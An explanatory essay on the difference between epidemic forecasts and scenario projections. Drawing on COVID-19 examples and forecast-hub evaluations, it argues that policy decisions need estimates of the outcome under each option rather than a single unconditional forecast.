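# Why epidemic forecasts need scenarios that compare policy options

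## What epidemic forecasts and scenario projections are

An epidemic forecast is a prediction of what will happen in an outbreak, such as how many people hospitals will admit next week or how many will die this month. A scenario projection is an estimate of what would happen if certain conditions held, such as how many people hospitals would admit over the winter if the government offered a booster vaccine to everyone over 50. Modellers had produced such numbers before 2020 for influenza, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock. COVID-19 brought them to a much larger audience, and to governments that had to decide quickly whether to close schools and workplaces.

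### From infection to the published count

Health departments can detect an infection only after it happens, through a positive test, a hospital admission or a death. Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 serial intervals*, estimated the delays from infection to each of these events for COVID-19, mainly from the records of UK hospital patients in the first wave. On average, symptoms began 4.2 days after infection, the positive test came at 6.4 days, admission at 7.6 and death at 16. Delays varied widely between patients, and for deaths the middle 95% ranged from under 4 days to almost 43. These patients were all ill enough to be hospitalised, so the testing delay in particular may not hold for mild cases.

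Reporting adds further delay. Death figures typically rose after their first release as late reports came in, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate* (2021).

Case counts also miss some infected people. Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues (2023) explain in *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* that the number of recorded cases depended on how many tests were available, which results laboratories had to report, and whether people had a reason to get or avoid a test. Rapid home tests made the counts less complete because fewer people then went to a clinic. Analysts came to rely on hospital admissions and deaths, which are recorded later but track the true number of infections more consistently. Testing a random sample of the population avoids the problem, but only the UK and Luxembourg did this on a large scale.

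### R and the generation time

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Ten infected people infect twenty others if R is 2, and five if it is 0.5. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R falls when people meet less or become immune, and it can rise again with a new variant. The final bulletin of the UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) put R for England between 1.0 and 1.2 and warned that this described transmission two to three weeks earlier. R also doesn't measure how many people are infected, so it can be 1 in an epidemic with 1,000 people infected or in a much larger one with 100,000.

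There is no clock in R either. The clock is the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person goes on to cause. Challen and colleagues put its average at 4.9 days for COVID-19. If every generation took exactly the average time $T$, daily infections would grow at a rate $r$ such that

$$R = e^{rT}$$

and they would double every $\ln 2 / r$ days. (*Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses the same two formulas for mosquito-borne viruses.) With an R of 2 and a generation time of 4.9 days, infections multiply about seventyfold in 30 days. A disease with the same R and a generation time of ten days would manage eightfold.

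London's daily hospital admissions doubled every 3.4 days before the lockdown of March 2020, according to trend lines in *Fitting to the UK COVID-19 outbreak*. They fell far more slowly than they had risen, halving every 11.5 days during the strict lockdown and every 34 days after it was partially relaxed on 11 May.

With growth this fast, the delays make the official figures far out of date. If infections double every 3.4 days, they double nearly five times in the 16 days from infection to death. The people dying on a given day would have caught the virus when daily infections were roughly a twenty-sixth of their current level. The delays also apply to any remedy. A restriction that starts today changes admissions about a week from now, and deaths later than that.

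An analyst can read a growth rate almost directly from smoothed counts. Converting it to R requires an assumption about how generation times vary from person to person, and different assumptions can give quite different values of R. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022), in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, give a second formula, $r = (R-1)/T$, which comes from a very simple epidemic model. London's early growth rate was about 0.21 a day. With a generation time of 4.9 days, the first formula gives an R of 2.8 and the second gives 2.0. The advantage of R is that it shows how much transmission a government has to prevent. At an R of 2, the epidemic starts to shrink only when more than half of all transmission is prevented.

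### Forecasts, nowcasts, scenario projections and counterfactuals

Someone driving to work can make four kinds of estimate about the journey. An estimate of the current length of the queue ahead, based on the phones of some of the drivers in it, is a nowcast. "I'll be in at ten past nine" is a forecast. "If I take the bypass I'll be there by nine, and if I stay on this road it'll be quarter past" is a pair of scenario projections. "If I'd left at eight I would have missed this traffic" is a counterfactual.

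In epidemiology, a nowcast estimates the present from partial data, as the British figures for R did. NFIDD's *Forecasting as an epidemiological problem* defines a forecast as an unconditional statement about the future. Anyone can therefore check it later against what happened. A scenario projection describes what would happen under stated conditions. According to Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, the most useful scenario projections still give the probabilities of outcomes if those conditions hold. Modellers usually don't estimate how likely the conditions themselves are.

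A counterfactual describes what would have happened under a different decision. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid Inquiry judged that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the report also included a modelled estimate that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths in the first wave if the mandatory lockdown of 23 March 2020 had begun on or immediately after 16 March. This difference can't be counted directly because the earlier lockdown never happened.

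To calculate a counterfactual, modellers typically fit a model to what happened and then rerun it with one thing changed. *Endemic-epidemic modelling of school closure to prevent spread of COVID-19 in Switzerland* changed transmission between age groups to represent different school policies and kept the other fitted quantities the same. Keeping them the same is a strong assumption, because some parents might have kept their children at home anyway if Swiss schools had stayed open while cases climbed.

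### Probabilities and intervals

A forecast should show how wrong it might be, which a single number cannot do. A probabilistic forecast spreads probability over the possible outcomes, usually as a list of quantiles. The 2.5% quantile, for example, is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 2.5% chance of falling below. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts from many teams, asked for 23 quantiles for each forecast of deaths. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* describes the 95% prediction interval as the range between the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

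Suppose a team's 95% interval for next week's deaths in some state is 300 to 900. The team is claiming a 95% chance that the count will fall in that range. One week's count can't show whether the claim was sound, but over many weeks, about 95% of a well-calibrated team's intervals should contain the outcome. An interval from zero to a million would always contain the count but would be useless, so forecasters try to make their intervals as narrow as they can while staying calibrated.

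Intervals should also widen with the forecast horizon, since what happens in a month depends on everything that happens before then. Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) made this point about COVID-19 models early in the pandemic in *Wrong but Useful*, and warned that a published interval usually covers only one source of uncertainty. It may reflect the scatter in past data but not the possibility that the whole model is wrong.

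### Two kinds of model

Holmdahl and Buckee divide epidemic models into two broad groups. A statistical model is a line or curve that the modeller fits to past data and extends. It does not represent how people infect each other. The first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, was of this type. Its makers took the shape of the epidemic curve from outbreaks in China and Italy and applied it elsewhere. This in effect assumed that other places would follow a similar course, including lockdowns. Statistical models can do well a week or a few weeks ahead, but they are poor at predicting when an epidemic will peak, whether it will come back, or what an intervention would achieve.

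A mechanistic model simulates transmission. The standard design sorts the population into people who are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered. For each simulated day, the computer calculates new infections from the number of contacts infectious people have, the chance of transmission per contact, and the share of those contacts who are still susceptible. It then moves people to their next group and starts the next day. The modeller can represent workplace closures by lowering the number of contacts from a chosen date and rerunning the simulation.

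An epidemic in a mechanistic model can die away because it runs out of susceptible people or because something cuts transmission. In the second case most people are still at risk, which is why the mechanistic models agreed in 2020 that infections could surge again once societies reopened. A modeller would struggle to get that result from a fitted curve.

Mechanistic models require a lot of information. In May 2020 nobody knew how long immunity lasted, how much people without symptoms spread the virus, or how many contacts people would have after restrictions ended. Sometimes there are too few data to build a mechanistic model. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* argued for using simple curves alongside mechanistic models, but still preferred mechanistic models because they can be used to test interventions.

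### Where a forecast ends and a projection begins

Plenty of models sit between the two groups. One of the most common needs only past infections, R and the generation time:

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_j w_j I_{t-j}$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, and $w_j$ is the chance that a transmission takes $j$ days. Expected infections today are R times a weighted sum of recent infections. To run the equation into the future, the modeller has to supply future values of R, so NFIDD describes predicting infections as a problem of predicting R. Many forecasters assume that R will stay at its current value.

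Whether a modeller produces a forecast or a scenario projection depends largely on how they treat future R. In a made-up region with 1,000 new infections a day and a generation time of 4.9 days, the simple growth formula gives about 2,800 a day after four weeks if R stays at 1.2. If the government closes workplaces and R drops to 0.8, it gives about 280. Those are two scenario projections. A forecaster who thinks the closure is as likely as not should put half the probability around 280 and half around 2,800. The average of that forecast, roughly 1,550, matches neither outcome. The forecast can't rank the two policies because it combines the outcomes of both.

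Forecasts and scenario projections differ in intent. Runge and colleagues point out that both rest on assumptions about behaviour and policy, and that both are in a sense conditional. A forecaster tries to include the uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast, while someone making a scenario projection chooses the conditions of interest and holds them fixed. A set of scenarios that covers the full range of uncertainty, with a probability attached to each, can be combined into a forecast.

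Not everyone uses these terms this way. SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the British government, published regular "medium-term projections" that extended recent trends. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 26 January 2022* (2022) carries the notice "These are not forecasts or predictions" and explains that the figures leave out any future change in policy or behaviour. The projections did not compare policies either. A 2026 study of chickenpox in Nanjing, *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, also reserves "projection" for a continuation of past patterns and "scenario" for a run with different assumptions. Readers who see the word "projection" alone have to check what the modellers held constant.

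### Who produced the numbers, and for which decisions

In Britain, SPI-M-O's work went to SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. University teams did much of the modelling, among them Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, Warwick and Cambridge. Each had its own models, and officials combined their estimates of R into a single range. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had run a yearly influenza forecasting challenge since 2013. That experience informed the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined forecasts from many models, one to four weeks ahead, into a single "ensemble" forecast. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) dates the hub to April 2020. Almost anyone could take part, and the contributors to *The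 United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) include people at Google, Walmart and a Maryland high school. A separate Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, produced scenario projections reaching 3 to 24 months ahead. Members of the public forecasting platforms Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also posted their own probabilities. In the first half of 2021, for *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) asked members of both platforms to predict US cases and deaths, and asked Metaculus members to predict vaccinations and the spread of a new variant too.

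The people reading these forecasts and projections had to decide when to tighten or lift restrictions, whether to close schools, how many beds and ventilators to find, who should get vaccines first, and whether to screen travellers. Forecasts informed some of the biggest of these decisions. French officials used regional forecasts when deciding on lockdowns and when moving hospital patients between regions, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness* (Nunes, Thommes and colleagues, 2024).

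The information health leaders needed varied with the decision. Lipsitch and colleagues list the main choices that American state and local health leaders described at a symposium in June 2022, with the information each one required. They mention forecasts by name for only one of these choices, the supply of beds, ventilators and protective equipment. For schools, jails and nursing homes, the leaders wanted to know how infection moved into, within and out of the building, and how much testing and infection control would change that. Even an accurate forecast of next month's cases wouldn't answer those questions.

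## Deciding whether a forecast is enough for the decision

An accurate forecast can badly mislead a government that is choosing between policies. As in the example of workplace closures, it averages over the things the government might do. If $Y$ is the number of deaths and $a$ is a policy that the government might adopt, then

$$P(Y) = \sum_a P(Y \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that the government adopts policy $a$, and $P(Y \mid a)$ is the probability of each death toll if it does. A scenario projection estimates something close to $P(Y \mid a)$, but, as *Everything Is Prediction* explains, observing that a policy was adopted differs from imposing it.

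### One number, two unknowns

Suppose a forecaster thinks that new restrictions are 80% likely, and expects 5,000 deaths over the winter with them and 40,000 without them. The mean forecast is

$$0.8 \times 5{,}000 + 0.2 \times 40{,}000 = 12{,}000$$

An official who sees only the forecast toll of 12,000 might decide that the country can tolerate it and not impose the restrictions, which would raise the expected toll to 40,000. The forecaster made no mistake, but the forecast was as low as 12,000 only because the forecaster expected the official to impose the restrictions.

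The forecast would also be 12,000 if 12,000 people would die with or without restrictions. It would even be 12,000 if restrictions made things worse, with 14,000 deaths under them and 4,000 without. The official needs separate estimates of deaths with and without restrictions, but has only the single forecast.

Publishing the whole probability distribution helps a little. It would have one peak around 5,000 and a smaller one around 40,000, so the official could at least see that something important is unsettled. But the official couldn't tell which policy goes with which peak, or whether the peaks have anything to do with policy. A 20% chance that a new variant is much deadlier could produce the same distribution.

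The forecast can also move when nothing about the virus has changed. If the forecaster hears that the cabinet is leaning towards restrictions and raises the probability of restrictions from 80% to 95%, the mean forecast falls from 12,000 to 6,750. Anyone watching that number might think the epidemic was easing and restrictions were no longer necessary.

More data on the epidemic so far won't solve this. In *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) compared two simulated courses of hospital admissions that shared the same history. In one, policy followed its actual course. In the other, people became eligible for vaccines earlier and mask mandates were stricter, and admissions peaked later and at a lower level. A method that only extends the recorded trend can't produce both curves, because both start from the same record. The simulation is poor evidence of how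 much masks or vaccines achieve, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the difference between the peaks.

Forecasters who hold policy constant avoid the averaging. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) does this for real-time forecasts, and gives the same model different sequences of future policy to compare options. A forecast that holds policy constant is a single scenario projection, and can be useful. *Chapter 5* of the UK government's official review of the pandemic reports that in autumn 2020, short-term projections of this type showed daily hospital admissions in England matching or passing the spring peak if nothing changed. That was a strong reason to consider acting, but it didn't help in choosing between policies.

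### Umbrellas and rain dances

For many decisions, a forecast is enough. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of two policymakers. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, which requires knowing whether rain dances cause rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. This policymaker only needs to know how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather.

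They express the difference in a formula. Let $X_0$ be the decision, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi$ the payoff, meaning how well things turn out for the policymaker. The gain from doing slightly more of $X_0$ is

$$\frac{d\pi(X_0, Y)}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

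The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given level of $Y$. An umbrella is very useful in a downpour and a nuisance on a dry day, so the policymaker has to predict the rain to work out this term. The second term is how much the action changes $Y$, multiplied by how much $Y$ matters. This term is zero for the umbrella because $\partial Y / \partial X_0$ is zero. The rain dance is valuable only if it affects the rain, so its first term is zero.

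The real example in "Prediction Policy Problems" is hip and knee replacement. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is only worthwhile for patients who will live long enough to benefit. The paper uses American insurance claims to predict which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery. It estimates that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery for about 38,500 high-risk patients who would have survived the year. Although the example was chosen to show pure prediction, the analysis had to leave out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them.

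If an action only helps people cope with an epidemic, a good enough forecast will do. If the action changes the outcome of the epidemic, the official needs a separate estimate of the outcome under each option. Those estimates are still predictions. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* notes that causal inference can be treated as a special kind of prediction, about what value something would have if a supposition were true.

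*Reimagining the machine learning life cycle to improve educational outcomes of students* criticises the division for skipping the step from a prediction to an intervention. The criticism is fair, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the policymaker knows the payoff function. That is a safe assumption when someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but an official who knows which hospital will fill up next week may still not know whether a field hospital nearby would relieve it, or whether anyone could staff it.

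### Applying the test

Modellers' time is limited, so the test is worth applying before asking for scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that ministers and officials often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence. SPI-M-O ended up "overwhelmed" by requests to model very specific scenarios and policy options.

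A hospital manager deciding how many nurses to roster next week needs only a forecast of admissions, because extra nurses won't change how many people fall ill. Whether the forecast is good enough depends on how accurate such forecasts are a week or two ahead.

Moving ventilators between regions doesn't change who catches the virus either, but it may change who dies. The official therefore has to apply the test to the number of patients who will need a ventilator, rather than to deaths. Suppose two regions have 100 ventilators each, and forecasters expect one to need 120 and the other 60. Moving 20 covers both. If the forecast interval for the second region reaches 95, the transfer is riskier than it looked, because that region would be left with 80. In both cases, forecasts for the two regions are enough to make the decision.

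Lockdown is closer to a rain dance, since people accept it almost entirely to reduce infections. The comparison is imperfect because lockdown also does a lot of direct harm whether or not it works. The official also needs to know how bad the epidemic would get without a lockdown. A measure that prevents 60% of deaths saves 24,000 people if 40,000 would have died and 600 if 1,000 would have. That baseline should come from a projection without the lockdown, because an ordinary forecast already includes some of the lockdown's expected benefit.

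Whether a forecast is enough to decide on a school closure depends on the reason for closing. A head teacher who closes a school because half the staff are likely to be ill next week is coping with the epidemic and needs only a forecast of staff absence. A minister who closes every school to slow transmission needs to know how much difference the closure would make.

Whether a forecast is enough to decide on a booster programme depends on how many people are eligible. For example, a health service might be considering a booster for 5,000 transplant patients. If forecasters expect 10% of them to be infected over the winter, and one in five of those infected would need a hospital bed, 100 would be admitted without the booster. A booster that halves the risk would prevent 50 of those admissions. If the forecast infection rate were 20%, it would prevent 100. The estimate of the booster's effect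 comes from vaccine studies, and the rest comes from a forecast. The programme is too small to alter the epidemic, so the forecast remains valid whether or not the programme goes ahead.

That stops being true if the service offers boosters to every adult. Infections may then fall among people who never had the booster, which would make the 10% in the sum wrong. For a decision of this size, the US Scenario Modeling Hub projected both options. Runge and colleagues describe how its fourteenth round compared boosters for a restricted age range with broader eligibility, to inform the CDC's vaccine advisers before autumn 2022. After the modellers presented the results, a follow-up round examined whether releasing the boosters earlier would help.

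Occasionally, an action that seems only to help a health system cope with an epidemic also changes the epidemic's course. If a government locks down only when hospitals are nearly full, extra beds may delay the lockdown and allow more infections. A health minister planning a large expansion would have to consider this effect, which a ward manager finding six more beds could ignore.

### Predicting the decision that the analysis is for

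In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski argues that analysis meant to inform a decision shouldn't try to predict that decision. He compares this to a poker player deciding whether to call a bet or fold. The player wants to know what is likely to happen in each case, and being told that they will probably fold doesn't help them choose.

Poker players use pot odds to decide whether to call. A player who risks 30 chips to win a pot of 90 should expect calling to be profitable when the chance of winning is above 25%. The calculation doesn't include the probability that the player will call. If the odds are poor and the player folds, the predicted loss never happens, but that doesn't make the analysis wrong. People did criticize epidemic models on those grounds, and the UK government's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* (2021)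 had to explain that it is misleading to compare a scenario that assumes no further intervention with what happened after the government intervened.

Kucharski thinks the confusion comes partly from weather forecasts, because they are the predictions people see most and people can't change the weather in response to them. He also describes how an epidemic forecast can become circular. If a forecaster assumes that people won't let things get out of hand, the model will never predict a disaster, and readers may conclude that they don't need to do anything. This is the same problem as in the 12,000 deaths example, but with the probability of restrictions close to 100%.

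He says that hardly any of the forty or so reports he contributed to SPI-M-O involved a forecast. The one clear exception was in early May 2021, when his team predicted that the Delta variant would make up most sequenced British cases by the middle of the month if it was as transmissible as they estimated. Even this forecast depended on policy, because it assumed that the reopening would go ahead as planned.

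He accepts that forecasting suits seasonal influenza, because it rarely leads to a large policy change during an outbreak. When $P(a)$ is close to 1 for the usual policy, the forecast involves very little averaging across policies.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People act on forecasts, and their actions can make the forecasts wrong. Suppose 5,000 people will die with restrictions and 40,000 without them, and an official will impose restrictions only if the forecast is above 20,000 deaths. Any forecast above 20,000 then leads to restrictions and 5,000 deaths, while any other forecast leads to no restrictions and 40,000 deaths, so no single figure will come true. The two conditional estimates, one for each policy, are correct whatever the official does.

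A forecast is called self-defeating when it causes changes that stop it from coming true. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, give Imperial College London's work of March 2020 as an example. Imperial projected millions of deaths in the absence of social distancing, Britain and the United States then took significant national action, and the epidemic moved away from the worst case. Imperial's figure was a projection for a scenario without social distancing, so the smaller death toll doesn't refute it. The same number issued as a forecast would have been wrong, possibly because it prompted action that reduced deaths. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly defends early models against the charge that their estimates had fuelled panic. A dire prediction can change people's behaviour enough to bring cases down.

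Record and Pershing also simulated the feedback, using a standard epidemic model in which people reduce their contacts in response to either the current number of infections or a forecast of the peak. Responding to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The peak fell further when the researchers inflated the forecast and was higher when they understated it. These percentages shouldn't be applied to COVID-19, because the simulated disease has a reproduction number of 10 before anyone reacts and the researchers chose the response rule for its simplicity. The direction of the effect follows almost automatically from the assumption that people are more careful when the forecast is worse.

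Still, the result raises the awkward question, which they discuss, of whether forecasters should exaggerate if it saves lives. They point out that trust builds up, or fails to, over a series of forecasts. Scenario projections remove much of the temptation to exaggerate, because a modeller can honestly publish the frightening number as the result of doing nothing, next to the number for doing something.

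Forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If a hospital short of ventilators uses a model to predict which patients will die, and doctors give the ventilators to everyone else, the patients predicted to die may do so, some of them because they had no ventilator. The model will then look highly accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* warns that this can happen when doctors use models of patients' outcomes to decide on treatment. It recommends paying less attention to predictive performance and more to how a model changes treatment and what happens to patients. Similarly, a forecast that masks will run out could cause a shortage if it leads every hospital to order twice as many.

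### Which probabilities a decision-maker still needs

Officials who ask for scenarios may still need to know how likely each one is. The journalist Fraser Nelson made this case in *My Twitter conversation with the chairman of the Sage Covid modelling committee* in December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread through Britain. Modellers had published scenarios with peaks as high as 6,000 deaths a day, and Nelson asked what the point of modelling was if it didn't show how likely any of them were. He particularly objected to one prominent study's assumption that Omicron was as deadly as Delta, when early evidence from South Africa suggested that it was milder. Analysts at JP Morgan had changed that one assumption and found that hospitals would probably cope without further restrictions.

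Graham Medley, who chaired the committee, replied that modellers generally model what they are asked to, and that decision-makers are mostly interested in situations where they have to make a decision. Medley and five colleagues gave a fuller answer in The Spectator Australia's *SPI-M modellers* (2021). They wrote that some groups had included milder versions of Omicron, but that it was not yet possible to tell which scenarios were more likely. According to the UK government, the modelling that SAGE considered that month included scenarios in which Omicron was anywhere from a tenth as severe as Delta to equally severe.

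The modellers had good reasons to be uncertain, but Nelson was right that the probabilities mattered. Sam Freedman defended the modellers in *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding*, but he reached much the same conclusion as Nelson about what was missing. He thought the scenarios showed that restrictions would make a significant difference to the numbers, but not that the numbers would definitely be high enough to require restrictions.

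The earlier example shows when this matters. Suppose the variant is either severe, with 40,000 deaths without restrictions and 5,000 with them, or a tenth as severe, with 4,000 and 500. Restrictions save 35,000 lives in the first case and 3,500 in the second. Suppose also that the official thinks restrictions are worth their social and economic cost only if they save at least 10,000 lives on average. If $q$ is the probability that the variant is severe, the official should impose them when

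$$35{,}000\,q + 3{,}500\,(1-q) > 10{,}000$$

which means when $q$ is above about 21%. An official who makes the choice without being given a probability is still acting as if $q$ were on one side of that line. Even a rough range from people who study severity would be better than leaving ministers to guess. If the official's threshold were 3,000 lives, restrictions would be worthwhile in both cases and nobody would have to estimate $q$.

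Officials also need to forecast other people's choices. One reader replied to Kucharski that modelling how the public responds to rising infections or to government restrictions might be useful, though difficult. In December 2021 many people in Britain were already staying at home without being ordered to. An official comparing lockdown with no lockdown has to estimate how much of this would happen under each.

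The argument against plain forecasts therefore survives in a narrower form. Decision-makers should compare their own options without assigning probabilities to them, and should put probabilities, as far as anyone can, on everything they don't control. If $s$ stands for those other things, such as the severity of a variant or the caution of the public, then what the official needs for each option is

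$$P(Y \mid a) = \sum_s P(Y \mid a, s)\,P(s \mid a)$$

The official's choice of option doesn't change the probability of a severe variant, but it may change the probability that the public is cautious. The probability $P(a)$ that the official chooses option $a$ no longer appears.

What belongs in $s$ depends on who is deciding. Runge and colleagues describe a Scenario Modeling Hub round from spring 2021 that varied vaccination and compliance with restrictions. Both were policy matters for the CDC, which was deciding how strongly to recommend each. A hospital administrator could influence neither, but might have used the same scenarios to anticipate staffing needs. Because government policy is outside the administrator's control, a forecast that averages over it is the right one to use, preferably with both humps shown. *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada* describes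 how Canada's public health agency served both kinds of reader, with COVID-19 forecasts that showed the current trajectory and short-term scenarios in which governments tightened or relaxed their measures.

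## Allocating beds, staff and supplies from forecasts of counts

An accurate enough forecast is sufficient for decisions such as rostering nurses, opening beds or moving ventilators. How accurate a forecast can be depends on how far ahead it reaches and whether it predicts cases, admissions or deaths.

### Deaths in two weeks and infections in six

Most of the people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it, because death comes 16 days after infection on average. Suppose R has been 1.3, the generation time is five days, and new restrictions cut R to 0.8 today. If delays vary as much as they did among the patients Challen and colleagues studied, the restrictions would prevent only about 10% of deaths over the next two weeks and about 25% over the next three. Late reporting would shrink the difference in the published figures further. A forecaster who guesses wrong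 about the restrictions can therefore be nearly right about deaths over the next two weeks.

Six weeks ahead, the guess about restrictions matters more than almost anything else. Infections multiply by R every five days, and six weeks contain 8.4 periods of five days:

$$1.3^{8.4} \approx 9.1 \qquad\qquad 0.8^{8.4} \approx 0.15$$

Daily infections would be about nine times today's level without the restrictions and about 0.15 times today's level with them, a sixtyfold difference. Daily deaths lag behind infections, but they would also be more than ten times higher without the restrictions, so forecasting deaths at this point depends largely on predicting whether the restrictions will be in place.

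Restrictions that start today hardly change hospital admissions over the next week, but in two weeks admissions would be nearly twice as high without them. A manager can roster next week's nurses from a forecast that ignores policy, but should be more careful with the roster for the week after.

### How accurate the pandemic forecasts were

Researchers later compared each model in several large collections of COVID-19 forecasts with a naive baseline, which predicts that every coming week will have the same count as the last observed week, with an interval around it for the usual variation. Anyone could make that forecast in a spreadsheet, so a model that is no more accurate adds little.

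Their main measure of error was the weighted interval score. It builds on a score for a single interval. If the interval runs from $l$ to $u$ and should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside})$$

and lower is better. A 95% interval of 300 to 900 deaths scores 600 if 700 people die. If 1,000 people die, the formula multiplies the miss of 100 by 40, and the score is 4,600. A more cautious interval of 200 to 1,100 would score 900 in both cases. The weighted interval score combines the scores for several intervals with the error of the median forecast, so a team can't do well by making its intervals either very narrow or very wide.

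Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) used this score to evaluate the US Forecast Hub's death forecasts in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. They covered 28 models and 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, with forecasts one to four weeks ahead. The hub's ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and beat it in every state. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Nine of the other models did no better than the baseline.

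The ensemble did worse when deaths were changing quickly, which is when hospitals most need the forecast. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some surges, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Errors were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. Two teams forecast all 50 states 20 weeks ahead, and their errors at 20 weeks were roughly three to four times their errors at one week, mainly because they underestimated how high deaths might go.

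The hub had asked for unconditional forecasts that allowed for every way the epidemic might change. According to Cramer and colleagues, most teams instead assumed a particular course of policy and behaviour, and only seven of the 28 models explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change. These assumptions do little harm to a forecast of deaths two weeks ahead. They matter more at longer horizons, because the ensemble blended forecasts made under different assumptions about policy and a reader couldn't separate them.

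Case forecasts were much less reliable. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020-2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead for the country, its states and its counties. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the country as a whole. As cases rose rapidly in the winter of 2020, and again with Delta and Omicron, 95% intervals contained the outcome less than half the time. The ensemble often predicted that cases would rise, but much more slowly than they did. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set, the 95% intervals missed the reported number of cases in most places, even one week ahead.

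Deaths are easier to forecast than cases partly because forecasters can use recent cases to predict deaths, but have no equally good early signal for cases. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) add in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* that deaths from a single burst of infections are spread over several weeks, which smooths the curve, and that countries recorded deaths more consistently than cases. They also say that a case forecast more than two weeks ahead holds only if transmission and testing stay the same, because each infected person typically infects others within a week.

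Sherratt and colleagues' results for 32 countries, from March 2021 to March 2022, fit this explanation. For cases, the European hub ensemble's typical error was 62% of the baseline's one week ahead and 90% four weeks ahead, so by then it had lost most of its advantage. For deaths, the figure rose only from 69% to 76%. They advise readers to put more weight on death forecasts than on case forecasts beyond two weeks.

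The results also depend on the period. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* was a preregistered evaluation of 15 models from January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable for most of the time. Two weeks ahead, the ensemble's error was at most half the baseline's for deaths and a little over 70% of the baseline's for cases. When the researchers added the previous autumn, with its rapidly changing restrictions, the ensemble no longer beat the baseline for cases three or four weeks ahead. Its 95% intervals for cases four weeks ahead contained the outcome only 13 times out of 19 in Germany and 10 times out of 19 in Poland.

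Even in the calmer period, most models missed the upturn in late February 2021, when the Alpha variant took over. Total cases had been falling because the old variant was declining faster than Alpha was growing. Only two of the teams forecasting for Germany represented the two variants separately, and they began on 1 March, when the rise was already visible. One of them went from making the most optimistic forecast to making the most pessimistic.

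Judging forecasters only by turning points like this one would reward a model that predicts a turn every week. The first model to predict the German upturn had already predicted several turns that didn't happen.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Some forecasts have improved since the pandemic. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) used AI to build models of COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US jurisdictions. Over the 2024/25 season, the best model had an average weighted interval score of 26, about 10% less error than the CDC hub's ensemble, which scored 29. The ensemble combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams, and most individual models struggled to match it during the pandemic. In a comparison over three weekly forecast dates, 14 of the system's strategies beat the ensemble, and most of the 14 came from recombining other methods.

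Revised data can give a model an unfair advantage when someone tests the model on a past season. Suppose a hospital system first reports 80 admissions for a week and corrects this to 100 a month later. A model that uses the 100 is using information that forecasters didn't have at the time. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) is about this problem and cites a 2026 project that avoided it by using AI to forecast several diseases before anyone knew the outcomes.

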